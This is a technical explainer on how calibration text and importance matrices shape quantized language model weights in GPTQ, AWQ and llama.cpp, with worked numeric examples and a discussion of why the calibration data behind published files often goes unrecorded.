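# Calibration datasets and importance matrices as unrecorded inputs to quantized models

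## Where calibration text enters a quantized model

Quantization stores a trained language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, with fewer bits each, mostly to save memory. Weights usually take 16 bits each after training. At that precision, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, fills roughly 15 GB of GPU memory (Fayyaz, 2026, *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization*). Using 4 bits per weight would cut that to about a quarter. For very large models, the saving can make it possible to run the model at all. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) compressed OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, to 3 bits per weight and fitted it onto one 80 GB GPU, whereas the 16-bit version needs five.

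Several of the most common quantization methods run a small sample of text, called the calibration text, through the model. They measure the numbers that pass between the model's layers and use those measurements to decide how to round each weight. The finished file does not include the calibration text and seldom identifies it precisely, so people who download the file often cannot find out which text was used.

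### Weights, activations and rounding

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers. The layers that matter here compute each output number by multiplying the inputs *x* by the matching weights in a row *w* and adding the results: *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + … The numbers that pass into and out of the layers are called activations. The model file stores the weights, which stay the same for any text, but activations exist only while the model is running and depend on the text it is processing.

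To quantize a group of weights, a program picks a step size, called the scale, and replaces each weight with a whole number of steps. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic rule as Q(*w*) = Δ · Round(*w*/Δ), where the scale Δ is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 2^(*N*−1), and *N* is the number of bits.

Four bits can hold the integers from −8 to 7. To store the weights −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04 in 4 bits each, the software divides the largest absolute value, 0.80, by 8 to get a scale of 0.1. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives −8, 3, 1 and 0. The file stores these integers and the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each integer by the scale, which gives −0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. The first weight is unchanged, the next two have changed slightly, and the smallest has become zero.

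The rounding so far has used no text. If some text produces activations 1, 2, 1 and 3 for this row, the original weights give an output of 0.10 and the rounded ones give −0.10. If the program instead stores a 4 in the second place, 0.33 becomes 0.4, even though 0.3 is closer. The output is then 0.10 again, because the error in the second weight cancels the errors in the third and fourth. If a different text produces activations 1, 2, 1 and 0, the original output is −0.02. Plain rounding gives −0.10, which is closer than the 0.10 that results from storing a 4. Whether the file should hold a 3 or a 4 in that place therefore depends on which text somebody ran.

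Real calibration averages over a great many activations, so no single sentence affects a weight this much, but the principle is the same. For each layer, Frantar and colleagues define the task as finding quantized weights Ŵ that minimize the squared difference between WX and ŴX, where W is the layer's original weight matrix and X holds the inputs that the calibration text produced at that layer. Changing the text changes X, which may change the best Ŵ.

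### Methods with and without calibration text

The simplest method is round-to-nearest, which turned 0.33 into a 3 above. It needs only the weights and the settings, so vLLM's *Choosing your dataset*, a guide to the compression library LLM Compressor, calls it "data-free".

NF4, the 4-bit format in the bitsandbytes library, is also data-free, but its levels are closer together near zero than at the extremes. According to *Towards Green AI* (2026), the software divides a weight matrix into blocks of, for example, 64 values, normalizes each block by a scale, and assigns every weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced the format, assumes that weights in general follow a bell curve centered on zero and sets the levels so that each would then receive about the same number of weights.

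llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, can work without text too. The documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, treats the standard llama.cpp presets as the normal route. It offers calibration data as an extra step for anyone who still finds the quantization errors too large.

The data-dependent methods in vLLM's guide are GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and AutoRound. GPTQ compensates for rounding errors by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded. AWQ scales up the weights that are multiplied by large activations before it rounds them. SmoothQuant, which targets 8-bit models with both weights and activations rounded, shifts some of the difficulty of rounding from the activations to the weights. AutoRound tunes the rounding decisions. llama.cpp is also data-dependent when the user supplies an importance matrix (imatrix), a file of average squared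 activations that it uses to decide which rounding errors to weight most heavily.

Calibration text can help identify which weights need the most precision, as an experiment by Lin and colleagues shows. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits but kept 1% of its weight channels in 16-bit form, and compared ways of choosing that 1%. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The full-precision model scored 10.86, and quantizing every channel raised this to 23.54. Protecting the channels with the largest weights barely helped (22.37), and protecting random channels did not help at all (24.23). Protecting the channels with the largest activations, which are measured by running text through the model, brought perplexity down to 11.39.

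The accuracy a publisher loses by skipping calibration depends on the bit width and on how many weights share a scale. Frantar and colleagues used one scale for each row of weights in OPT-175B, which had a perplexity of 8.34 at full precision. At 4 bits, perplexity was 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with round-to-nearest, which uses no calibration text. At 3 bits, it was 8.68 with GPTQ and about 7,300 with round-to-nearest. Lin and colleagues gave every 128 weights their own scale, and the gap at 4 bits nearly closed. For Llama-2 7B, perplexity was 5.47 at full precision, 5.73 with round-to-nearest, 5.69 with GPTQ and 5.60 with AWQ. So at 4 bits with small groups, calibration text improves perplexity modestly, and someone who distrusted it could skip it with fairly little loss, though that gets harder at 3 bits and below.

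The division between the two families is not strict. A scheme that fixes the scales for *activations* in advance also needs sample text, even if it rounds the weights to nearest. vLLM's guide puts NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, in this class. There are also fewer good data-free options at smaller file sizes. Among llama.cpp's formats, the I-quants typically need an importance matrix for best results, according to the software guide *Working with Quantized Models*.

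### What the text is, and how much of it

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, found that researchers usually sample calibration text at random from web text or from the data that trained the model. The usual amount is 128 samples of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in all, about as much English as two novels. Frantar and colleagues took their 128 segments from C4, a large collection of crawled web pages, and stressed that GPTQ was therefore calibrated without task-specific text. Lin and colleagues took a small sample from the Pile, another training collection, for much the same reason. Wikipedia text is the other standard choice, usually through the WikiText dataset.

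These habits have lasted. *SpectrumQuant* (2026) uses 128 samples by default, in line with earlier calibrated methods, and *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) uses 128 samples from WikiText-2. Some recent work on heavy compression has moved toward larger and more specialized sets. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026), which compresses reasoning models to 1.58 bits per weight, calibrates on mathematics and programming problems. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) combines educational web pages, mathematics, code and instructions, with 128 to 2,048 sequences from each domain.

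A dataset's name does not identify the calibration text, because the samples are random. Williams and Aletras drew ten non-overlapping calibration sets from each of five sources, and the description "128 samples from C4" fits all ten of the C4 sets equally well. Identifying the text requires the sampling code, the random seed and the exact copy of the dataset, or the text itself.

### Who chooses it

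Sometimes the model's maker chooses the calibration text. Qwen's documentation advises people who fine-tune a Qwen model on their own dataset to calibrate on the same data when they make a GPTQ version. This is sensible advice, but it can mean the calibration text is private.

Very often, the calibration text is a tool's default. The example code in AMD's *Quark ONNX Quantization Tutorial For GPTQ* loads validation text from the Pile unless the user specifies something else. The GPTQ example for Keras, a machine learning library, uses a slice of WikiText-2, though a comment in the code recommends a larger and more representative set for real use. FriendliAI, a hosting company, carries the description of a quantized model whose publisher kept the default mix in NVIDIA's quantization tool, which is 2,048 samples from a collection of news articles and an NVIDIA post-training dataset. The post-training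 dataset is gated, so users must obtain access before they can download it. In its instructions for one of its machines, NVIDIA selects only the news articles and explains that this avoids the need for access.

The remaining group is community publishers, the individuals and small companies who quantize other people's models and upload the results to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Their openness varies widely. In the discussion thread *What text do you use to make the imatrix for your uploads*, one publisher answers, "I cannot share the text I use", but says it includes a public file, groups_merged.txt. The publisher thinks the choice is "generally not super critical", but also warns that others have not compared these files much with anyone else's. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, describes its text as coming from "diverse sources", refined for coding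 agents, chat and multilingual use, and releases the resulting importance matrix. Among these examples, bartowski, a prolific individual publisher, discloses the most. *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* provides both the importance matrix and the text behind it, which consists of ordinary prose together with reasoning and tool-calling conversations, laid out in the model's own chat format.

The amounts vary as well, by a factor of more than sixty:

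| Source | Text | Samples × tokens each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, example | WikiText-2 | 256 × 256 | 65,536 |
| *What text do you use to make the imatrix for your uploads* | groups_merged.txt and undisclosed text | not stated | about 160,000 |
| Frantar and colleagues | C4 web text | 128 × 2,048 | 262,144 |
| AMD, default | Pile validation text | 128 × 2,048 | 262,144 |
| bartowski | prose, reasoning and tool use | 583 × 512 | 298,496 |
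| *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* | mathematics and code | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,194,304 |

### The inputs to a quantized file

Recreating a file made with a data-dependent method requires the full-precision weights, the exact version of the quantization tool, the settings, and the calibration text. A publisher can identify the first three in a few words. bartowski's page for Qwen3.8 27B links to the original model, gives the llama.cpp release as b10419, and lists the format of every file, such as Q4_K_M. In 2024, the same publisher's *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of Sailor2-20B-Chat* gave the same kinds of details, but for the calibration text it gave only a link to a GitHub snippet page, which its owner can edit at any time. The publisher in the discussion thread would not share its calibration text.

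If the text that guided a file's rounding is unidentified, nobody else can repeat the quantization and compare the results, even when everything else about the file is known. Whether the gap matters beyond that depends on how strongly the text can change a model's behavior, and the evidence is mixed. *SpectrumQuant* reports broadly consistent results with three different calibration datasets. Williams and Aletras, who tested older methods, found that performance on some tasks could vary substantially with the choice. The missing record would be a minor problem if *SpectrumQuant*'s result held everywhere. But if Williams and Aletras's finding is closer to the truth, two files with the same name, format and size could differ in ways their users cannot trace.

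Closing the gap takes three things that software engineers already use for other kinds of files. A digest is a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Changing even one byte changes the string, so it identifies the file's exact bytes. A provenance record is a publisher's list of what went into the finished file, including the digests of the inputs, the tools and the settings. An attestation is a provenance record digitally signed by an identifiable party, so readers know who vouches for it and can detect later changes.

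## How GPTQ and AWQ use calibration text

For each layer, GPTQ and AWQ look for rounded weights Ŵ that keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. This is the squared difference between the outputs of the original weights W and those of the rounded weights on the calibration text. X holds the layer's inputs, with one column for each token of the text.

This formula does not include the text the model generates. Calibration text affects the rounding only through the numbers it produces inside the model, regardless of whether it is accurate or offensive. Researchers can also change the formula. For example, *Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025) adds a penalty computed on pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

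### Errors that cost nothing

Each output depends on one row of W, so the software can deal with the rows separately. Take a row with two weights, and let e₁ and e₂ be their rounding errors. On a token with inputs x₁ and x₂, the output is off by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂. Squaring that and averaging over the text gives

e₁² · avg(x₁²) + e₂² · avg(x₂²) + 2e₁e₂ · avg(x₁x₂)

The text has contributed only three averages. For a longer row, the formula likewise needs the average product of every pair of inputs, and these averages form a square matrix proportional to XXᵀ. Birnick (2025), in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization*, notes that GPTQ's result depends on the inputs only through this matrix, so two texts with no words in common would produce the same weights if their matrices matched.

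Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal on every token of the calibration text. Raising w₁ by 0.5 and lowering w₂ by 0.5 then leaves every output unchanged, so the formula gives zero for these two large errors. On other text, where x₁ and x₂ differ, the same errors could change the outputs substantially. In general, the formula gives zero for any combination of weight errors whose total effect on the output is zero on every calibration token.

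Birnick points out that if the calibration text supplies fewer input vectors than a layer has inputs, the layer must have free directions, along which weight errors don't change its output on that text. The usual sample of 262,144 tokens supplies far more vectors than a layer with a few thousand inputs needs to avoid this. But a direction can still be so rare in the sample that errors along it barely change the output, and rounding errors tend to collect there.

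In the extreme case, an input stays at exactly zero throughout the calibration text. LLM Compressor's *llmcompressor.modifiers.quantization.gptq.gptq_quantize* checks for such inputs and sets every weight attached to them to zero. This does no harm if the input is zero on all text, and Frantar and colleagues found that OPT-66B has a significant fraction of such dead units in its early layers. But if an input responds only to material that the calibration text lacks, the quantized model loses those weights.

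### GPTQ, one column at a time

Frantar and colleagues use the Hessian of the objective, H = 2XXᵀ, which is the matrix of its second derivatives. Because the objective is quadratic in the rounding errors, H is enough to calculate how much any combination of them increases the objective. The procedure processes the model one block at a time. A block is the group of layers that repeats through the network, and it has six layers in the models they compressed.

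1. Load a block, run the calibration inputs through it, and add up H for each of its layers.
2. Add a small constant to every entry on the diagonal of H, equal to 1% of the average diagonal entry. This step, damping, keeps the arithmetic stable.
3. Invert H.
4. Round the first column of W, which holds all the weights that multiply input 1, to the nearest allowed values. Then adjust the columns that still await rounding, so that they cancel as much of the new output error as possible.
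5. Repeat step 4 for each remaining column.
6. Send the block's inputs through the newly quantized block, and use the results as calibration inputs for the next one.

The adjustment in step 4 has an exact formula. When GPTQ rounds a weight *w*_q to quant(*w*_q), it changes the unrounded weights in the same row by

δ = −(*w*_q − quant(*w*_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

The numerator is the rounding error, and the column of H⁻¹ spreads it over the other weights. Roughly, weights whose inputs rise and fall with input q change a lot, and weights on unrelated inputs barely change. H depends only on the inputs, so all the rows of W share it and the software needs to invert only one matrix per layer, which makes the method practical for large models. Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B in about four hours on a single GPU.

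### Two weights and two texts

A row of two weights is enough to show the calibration text changing a stored value. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both 0.4 and the scale is 1, each weight must become a whole number. Plain rounding gives (0, 0) regardless of the text.

Suppose each input has an average square of 1, and the average product of the two inputs is *r*. Without the factor of 2 and the damping, H is then [[1, *r*], [*r*, 1]]. The inputs usually rise and fall together if *r* is 0.9 and are uncorrelated if *r* is 0.

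GPTQ rounds *w*₁ to 0, which leaves an error of −0.4. The inverse of H is [[1, −*r*], [−*r*, 1]] divided by 1 − *r*², so the formula raises *w*₂ from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.4*r*. On the text with *r* = 0.9, *w*₂ becomes 0.76 and rounds to 1, so the file stores (0, 1). On the text with *r* = 0, *w*₂ stays at 0.4 and rounds to 0, so the file stores (0, 0).

Each pair is the better choice on its own text. The average squared output error is e₁² + e₂² + 2*r*e₁e₂, which gives these values:

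| Stored pair | Error on text with *r* = 0.9 | Error on text with *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.608 | 0.320 |
| (0, 1) | 0.088 | 0.520 |

When the two inputs are nearly equal, the output depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights, which is 0.8, and 0 + 1 is much closer to that than 0 + 0. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the output doesn't depend on the sum in this way, so moving *w*₂ all the way to 1 only adds error.

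Using the wrong text can raise the error by very different amounts. On the correlated text, the pair that suits uncorrelated inputs has about seven times the error of the other pair, while using the other pair on uncorrelated inputs raises the error by a little over 60%.

The change happens at *r* = 0.25, where the adjusted *w*₂ is exactly 0.5 and both pairs have an error of 0.40. A text with *r* = 0.24 produces (0, 0) and one with *r* = 0.26 produces (0, 1), though a reader could not tell from the words which text had the higher *r*. A real layer has millions of weights, and after thousands of small adjustments some will be near a midpoint. Swapping one ordinary text sample for another should therefore change some stored integers, even if the model behaves about the same.

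### Damping limits the text's influence

Damping also limits how closely the rounding follows the calibration text. Birnick shows that adding a constant to the diagonal is equivalent to adding artificial calibration inputs, each nonzero in only one of the layer's inputs. With enough of this artificial data, ordinary rounding is optimal.

In the two-weight example, damping of λ changes the adjusted weight to 0.4 + 0.4*r*/(1 + λ). At the standard 1%, with *r* = 0.9, *w*₂ comes to 0.756 instead of 0.76 and still rounds to 1. The stored pair would return to (0, 0) only if λ exceeded 2.6, or 260% of the average diagonal entry. The usual setting therefore barely reduces the text's influence in a case as clear as this. Damping matters more in directions where the text produces little activation, because the added constant may be larger than the measured value.

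Tools let users set the damping, and users vary it. LLM Compressor's default is 1%, but the sample configuration in vLLM's *llmcompressor.modifiers.quantization.gptq* uses 0.1%. If LLM Compressor cannot invert a layer's H even after damping, it logs a warning and rounds that layer's weights to the nearest quantized values. A file labeled GPTQ can therefore contain layers whose weights were not adjusted using the calibration text.

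### A slanted grid

GPTQ works surprisingly well for a method that never revisits a weight it has rounded. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, and Birnick, working independently, explained this by proving that GPTQ gives the same results as Babai's nearest plane algorithm, a 1986 method for finding a nearby point on a lattice, provided both process the columns in matching order.

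A lattice is a regular grid of points that may be stretched or slanted. Each choice of whole numbers for a row of weights corresponds to one grid point. The original weights correspond to a target that usually lies between the points, and the distance from the target to a grid point is the output error on the calibration text. The calibration inputs determine the shape of the grid. When the inputs are uncorrelated and equal in size, as at *r* = 0, the grid is square, and rounding each weight separately finds the closest point. At *r* = 0.9 the grid is strongly slanted, and plain rounding may miss the closest point. Finding the exact closest point is NP-hard in general, so GPTQ fixes one coordinate at a time, which gives a good approximation.

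Because the two procedures match, Babai's error guarantee also covers GPTQ. Chen and colleagues use it to derive an upper limit on the error for a row of weights. For the two-weight example, the limit is (2 − *r*²)/4, or about 0.30 at *r* = 0.9. With plain rounding, the error on the same text can reach 0.95, when both weights are off by half a step in the same direction.

That limit applies only to the calibration inputs, and it assumes that every adjusted weight stays within the range the format can store. If an adjustment pushes a weight outside that range, the software has to clip it, which can introduce large errors. According to Chen and colleagues, clipping is essentially absent in formats such as NVFP4, where only 16 weights share a scale.

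### Later blocks inherit earlier choices

Because of step 6, the text also affects the model indirectly. Every block after the first receives inputs that earlier rounding has altered, so changing the text changes both the errors that reach a late block and that block's matrix H. Frantar and colleagues found that calibrating on these altered inputs noticeably improved the results with negligible extra computation.

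Birnick argues that this makes GPTQ's target slightly wrong, because GPTQ approximates the original weights' outputs on the altered inputs when it should approximate their outputs on the original inputs. The remedy is to compute full-precision weights that best reproduce the original outputs from the altered inputs, and then run GPTQ on those weights. A newer algorithm, Qronos, does essentially this, and Birnick cites experiments in which it improves quality. It also makes the result depend more on the calibration text, which now changes the weights before any rounding.

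### AWQ scales first and rounds afterwards

Lin and colleagues observed that the weights attached to large activations matter most. Their method, AWQ, gives these weights more precision without storing extra bits. It multiplies them by a factor *s* and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged but reduces the rounding error.

In the previous section's worked example, the row had a scale of 0.1, so a weight of 0.33 rounds to 0.3, an error of 0.03. If the software doubles the weight to 0.66 and halves the input, the weight rounds to 0.7, giving an effective weight of 0.35 and an error of 0.02. The error on a single weight can grow or shrink, but the average error reliably falls. Rounding to the nearest step is off by about a quarter of a step on average, whatever the size of the weight, and dividing the input by *s* divides that error by *s*.

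Large factors can increase the error in other weights, because a scaled-up weight may become the largest in its group, and the whole group then needs a larger step. Lin and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B at 3 bits by scaling up the 1% of channels with the most important weights. Doubling them cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Multiplying them by 4 was slightly worse, at 12.36, because it enlarged the step for 21% of the groups, compared with 8% at a factor of 2.

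AWQ uses the calibration text to choose how much to scale each input channel's weights. It runs the text through the model and records each channel's average magnitude. The scaling factor is that average raised to a power α between 0 and 1. If two channels average 4 and 1, α = 0 scales neither, α = 0.5 multiplies the stronger channel's weights by 2, and α = 1 multiplies them by 4. AWQ tries 20 values of α for each layer. For each value, it scales and rounds the weights, then measures the output error on the calibration inputs. It keeps the α with the lowest error. On OPT-6.7B, the full method reached a perplexity of 11.39, matching an experiment that kept 1% of the channels in 16-bit form.

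AWQ then rounds each scaled weight to the nearest step. It doesn't adjust one weight to compensate for the rounding error in another, so the calibration text affects the result only through the channel factors. All weights that multiply the same input share one factor, so AWQ cannot use the text to favor any one of them.

Before rounding, AWQ also clips the largest weights in a group to a limit if the resulting smaller step size lowers the overall error. If an implementation measures this error on the layer's outputs, the calibration text influences the clipping limits as well. The text then changes the step size, but AWQ still rounds each weight to the nearest step. Gong, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMC* that clipping helped at 3 bits and did some harm at 4 bits when only the weights were quantized.

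In the two-weight example, *r* would not affect AWQ's result if both inputs have the same average magnitude, because they then get the same factor for every α. Multiplying both weights by the same number also multiplies their shared step by that number, so the rounding doesn't change. Both texts lead to (0, 0). AWQ is therefore more predictable than GPTQ here, but its error on the correlated text is 0.608, compared with 0.088 for GPTQ.

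### How much of the text gets through

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the usual 262,144 tokens of calibration text produce about 1.07 billion input values. GPTQ condenses these to H, which is symmetric and so holds about 8.4 million distinct values. AWQ keeps 4,096 averages and one setting chosen from 20, although it needs the inputs themselves temporarily to make that choice. llama.cpp's importance matrix is nearly as compact, since it keeps only the average square of each input, which corresponds to the diagonal of H.

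The difference affects how much text each method needs and how much its result depends on the particular sample. Estimating a few thousand averages takes less text than estimating millions of average products, and Lin and colleagues found that AWQ with 16 sequences of text beat GPTQ with 192. They also calibrated OPT-6.7B at 3 bits on either biomedical abstracts or company emails, and tested each version on both. Using the mismatched text raised GPTQ's perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points and AWQ's by 0.5 to 0.6. This was one small model at a harsh setting, in a paper promoting AWQ, but *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) also found GPTQ more sensitive than AWQ to the language of the calibration text. It also found that in one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B after AWQ, the same channels had the largest activations in every language, and only the sizes of the peaks shifted.

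Two AWQ files made with different calibration texts can differ in many stored numbers and still behave much alike. A small change in a channel's average changes its scaling factor, and therefore every scaled weight in that channel. It can also change the step size of any group that contains those weights. AWQ usually folds the matching division into the operation before the layer, so that operation's numbers change too.

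An AWQ file is easier to document because its rounding depends on the calibration text only through the channel factors and clipping limits. Given these, another person could repeat the rounding without the text. For GPTQ, they would need the matrix H for every layer. At 16 bits per value, H for the layer above would take up about 17 MB, twice the size of the 4-bit layer it helped to produce.

### Bit width and group size

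Every bit removed from the format doubles the step size. That roughly doubles the rounding errors and quadruples their squares, so there is more error for a calibrated method to reduce. Lin and colleagues' 3-bit perplexities for Llama-2 7B, set beside the 4-bit ones already given, show the effect (the full-precision model scores 5.47):

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, no text | 5.73 | 6.66 |
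| GPTQ | 5.69 | 6.43 |
| AWQ | 5.60 | 6.24 |

Calibration helps GPTQ about six times as much at 3 bits as at 4 bits, and it helps AWQ about three times as much. A badly chosen calibration text therefore probably hurts quality more at 3 bits.

Smaller groups, by contrast, leave less error for the calibration text to reduce. When fewer weights share a scale, an unusually large weight increases the step size for fewer others, so rounding errors are smaller before the text is used. Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B to 2 bits and got a perplexity of 9.58 with groups of 128, 9.18 with groups of 64 and 8.94 with groups of 32.

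In GPTQ, group size also determines whether the text can affect the scales, and implementations differ on this. Frantar and colleagues describe setting each group's scale during quantization, from weights that earlier adjustments have changed, so the text affects the scales as well as the integers. LLM Compressor computes the scales before it makes any adjustments. Two GPTQ files made from the same model and text at the same bit width can therefore differ.

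### Column order and sample order

GPTQ's result depends on the order in which it rounds the columns, because it can compensate for a column's rounding error only by adjusting columns it hasn't rounded yet, and none remain after the last. In the two-weight example at *r* = 0.9, starting with *w*₂ would have produced (1, 0) instead of (0, 1), even though both pairs have the same error on that text.

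By default, GPTQ quantizes columns from first to last. A common alternative, which Chen and colleagues call act-order, starts with the columns whose inputs have the largest average squares. The calibration text determines those averages, so it also affects the quantized weights through the column order. On the original LLaMA 7B at 3 bits, Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.81 for GPTQ in the default order, which is worse than the 7.01 from plain rounding without calibration text. Reordering the columns lowered GPTQ's perplexity to 6.53. Chen and colleagues devised a more elaborate ordering that lowers the theoretical error limit further, but the gains in accuracy were modest.

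LLM Compressor offers two versions of the reordering. The first groups weights by their original positions and uses the calibration text only to set the order of rounding. The second sorts the columns by activation before forming the groups, so the text also determines which weights share a scale. In the second version, the library must save a map from columns to groups along with the weights. This map coarsely ranks the layer's inputs by how strongly the calibration text activated them, so the saved file retains a little information about the text.

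The order of the samples matters much less. H is a sum over tokens, so reordering the samples changes it only through tiny floating-point differences, which could alter the rounding of a weight that lies almost exactly on a midpoint. Shuffling a dataset does matter if the tool then takes only the first 128 entries, because it changes which texts are included.

Token order within a sample does affect the result, because the model's activations at each token depend on the tokens before it. Gong and colleagues scrambled the tokens within each WikiText-2 calibration sample and quantized Llama-2 7B to 3 bits. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 0.568 with GPTQ and by 0.156 with AWQ. The scrambled samples contained the same tokens as the originals, so even a count of each token in a calibration set would not be enough to reproduce the quantized file.

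## How llama.cpp computes and uses an importance matrix

llama.cpp keeps its measurements of the calibration text, the average square of each layer input, in a separate file, the importance matrix. A publisher creates the file with a program named llama-imatrix and passes it to a second program, llama-quantize, which writes the smaller model.

The developer ikawrakow introduced the method in January 2024, in pull request 4861. Follow-up changes extended it to all the K-quants, llama.cpp's main family of formats, and to older formats such as Q4_0, though the project's developers disagreed about including the older formats. The first version of llama-imatrix ran only on the CPU. In *Add importance matrix calculation to non-CPU back-ends*, ikawrakow noted that many people already wanted to try different texts, but the slow speed made this difficult. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize*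 program now marks the importance matrix as "highly recommended".

### One number per column

The method starts from the same average squared output error as GPTQ. For a row of any length, with rounding errors *e*ⱼ and inputs *x*ⱼ, this is

Σⱼ *e*ⱼ² · avg(*x*ⱼ²) + Σⱼ≠ₖ *e*ⱼ*e*ₖ · avg(*x*ⱼ*x*ₖ)

GPTQ uses both sums. ikawrakow's derivation ignores the second one, which contains the products of different inputs, and leaves

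average squared output error ≈ Σⱼ avg(*x*ⱼ²) · *e*ⱼ²

The importance of column *j* is avg(*x*ⱼ²), often written E[*x*²]. If one input has an average square of 9 and another of 1, a rounding error on the first input's weight counts nine times as much as an equal error on the second's.

Dropping the second sum is reasonable for plain rounding. The signs of the rounding errors don't depend on which inputs rise and fall together, so the products tend to cancel across thousands of weights. But GPTQ needs those products to make one error offset another, so llama.cpp can't do this without them.

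In the previous section's example, with two weights of 0.4 and a scale of 1, both texts gave each input an average square of 1. They therefore produce the same importance matrix, and the shortened formula selects the stored pair (0, 0) for both. On the text with *r* = 0.9, that pair has about seven times the error of (0, 1).

Storing one value per input keeps an importance matrix small. The one that the publisher aney offers for Ornith 1.0 9B contains 1.28 million numbers, or one for every 7,000 of the model's roughly 9 billion weights. The small project qwantize takes an intermediate approach, searching for scales using the products of inputs within blocks of 32 columns and ignoring those between blocks. For a layer with 9,728 inputs, it stores about 311,000 values, 32 times as many as an importance matrix would need. The full matrix of products would have almost 95 million entries.

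### Running the text through the model

llama-imatrix takes a full-precision model and a plain text file. It converts the whole file to tokens and cuts them into chunks of equal length, discarding whatever is left over at the end. A file of 300,000 tokens cut into chunks of 512 makes 585 chunks, and the last 480 tokens go unused. The user can also skip some chunks at the start or set a maximum number.

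The program cuts the text without regard to where a document or conversation ends, so a chunk may begin in the middle of a sentence or hold the end of one article and the start of an unrelated one. The model processes each chunk without the previous one as context. If the model expects a special token at the beginning of a text, the program replaces the chunk's first token with it. aney used a modified llama-imatrix that accounts for these boundaries, with 4 million tokens in chunks of 512 and 16,000. aney found that the resulting model was clearly better than a standard quantized one, but gave no figures and did not separate the effect of the boundaries from that of the matrix itself.

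As the chunks pass through the model, the program collects statistics from the matrix multiplications in the model's blocks. According to the source code in llama.cpp's *imatrix.cpp*, it squares each input, adds the result to a running total for that column, and counts the tokens. It ignores any multiplication that covers fewer than 16 tokens. A developer has left a comment in the code asking "why are small batches ignored (<16 tokens)?"

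By default, the program also skips output.weight, the matrix at the end of the model that turns the last activations into a score for each possible next token. Users can include it with an option, but llama.cpp's documentation says it is typically better to quantize this matrix without importance values. The early documentation attributed this advice to ikawrakow's personal experience.

Chat models are trained on text that contains special tokens, such as a marker that opens the user's turn. By default, llama-imatrix treats a marker in the text file as ordinary characters and splits it into several ordinary tokens, which the model would rarely receive in a real conversation. The option `--parse-special` makes llama-imatrix read the marker as a special token. The same text file can therefore produce two different matrices, and a publisher who writes calibration text in a model's chat format,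 as bartowski does, needs the option for the markers to work.

### Totals, merging and file formats

For each weight matrix, the current file format stores the sum of the squared inputs for each column and the number of tokens used to compute those sums. Because these are stored separately, llama-imatrix can merge several importance matrices by simply adding their sums and counts, which gives essentially the same result as processing all the texts in one run.

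Each token carries equal weight in the merged matrix, whichever text it came from. If a column has an average square of 2 on 90,000 tokens of program code and 6 on 10,000 tokens of Polish, the merged average is 2.4, close to the value for code. A publisher who wants the two to count equally has to supply similar amounts of each. Nobody can work out the separate averages from the merged file alone.

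The older format, usually a .dat file, made merging less reliable. It stored each column's average multiplied by the number of chunks, without recording the chunk length. When llama-imatrix loads such a file, it assumes the chunk length matches its current setting. If a publisher merges a .dat file made from 100 chunks of 512 tokens with one made from 100 chunks of 2,048, the program weights them equally, although the second covers four times as much text. compilade (2024), another llama.cpp developer, proposed the current format in *imatrix : use GGUF to store importance matrices*, and the project adopted it in July 2025. It uses GGUF, the container llama.cpp uses for models, and records the chunk length, the number of chunks and the path of the text file, some of which llama-quantize copies into the finished model.

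Users can also convert between the two formats or use llama-imatrix to compute statistics on a matrix. One statistic is the share of columns whose average square exceeds 0.00001, which helps show whether the text left part of a layer inactive. Another is entropy, which is highest when importance is spread evenly. Four equally important columns have an entropy of 2 bits, but if one holds 97% of the importance and the others 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. These statistics describe how the text activated the model, but users cannot identify the text from them.

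### From importance to scale

llama.cpp uses the importance matrix to choose scales. For each group of weights, it searches for the scale that brings the important weights back closest to their original values. Publishers sometimes mistakenly assume that the matrix gives important weights more bits. bartowski admitted in August 2024 to spreading this mistake, and traced it to ExLlamaV2, another program that does use measurements to distribute bits.

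Take a group of two weights, 1.0 and 0.6, in a format whose largest integer is 1. The software stores both as 1, so both come back as the scale itself. The best scale is then the average of the two weights, with each counted according to its importance:

| Importance of the two columns | Calculation | Scale | Error on 1.0 | Error on 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 | 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
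| (9, 1) | (9 × 1.0 + 0.6) / 10 | 0.96 | −0.04 | +0.36 |
| (1, 9) | (1.0 + 9 × 0.6) / 10 | 0.64 | −0.36 | +0.04 |

All three files hold the same integers but different scales, so the model uses different weights. Choosing the wrong text increases the error in this example. On a text with importance (9, 1), the scale 0.96 has a weighted squared error of 0.144, while 0.64 has 1.168.

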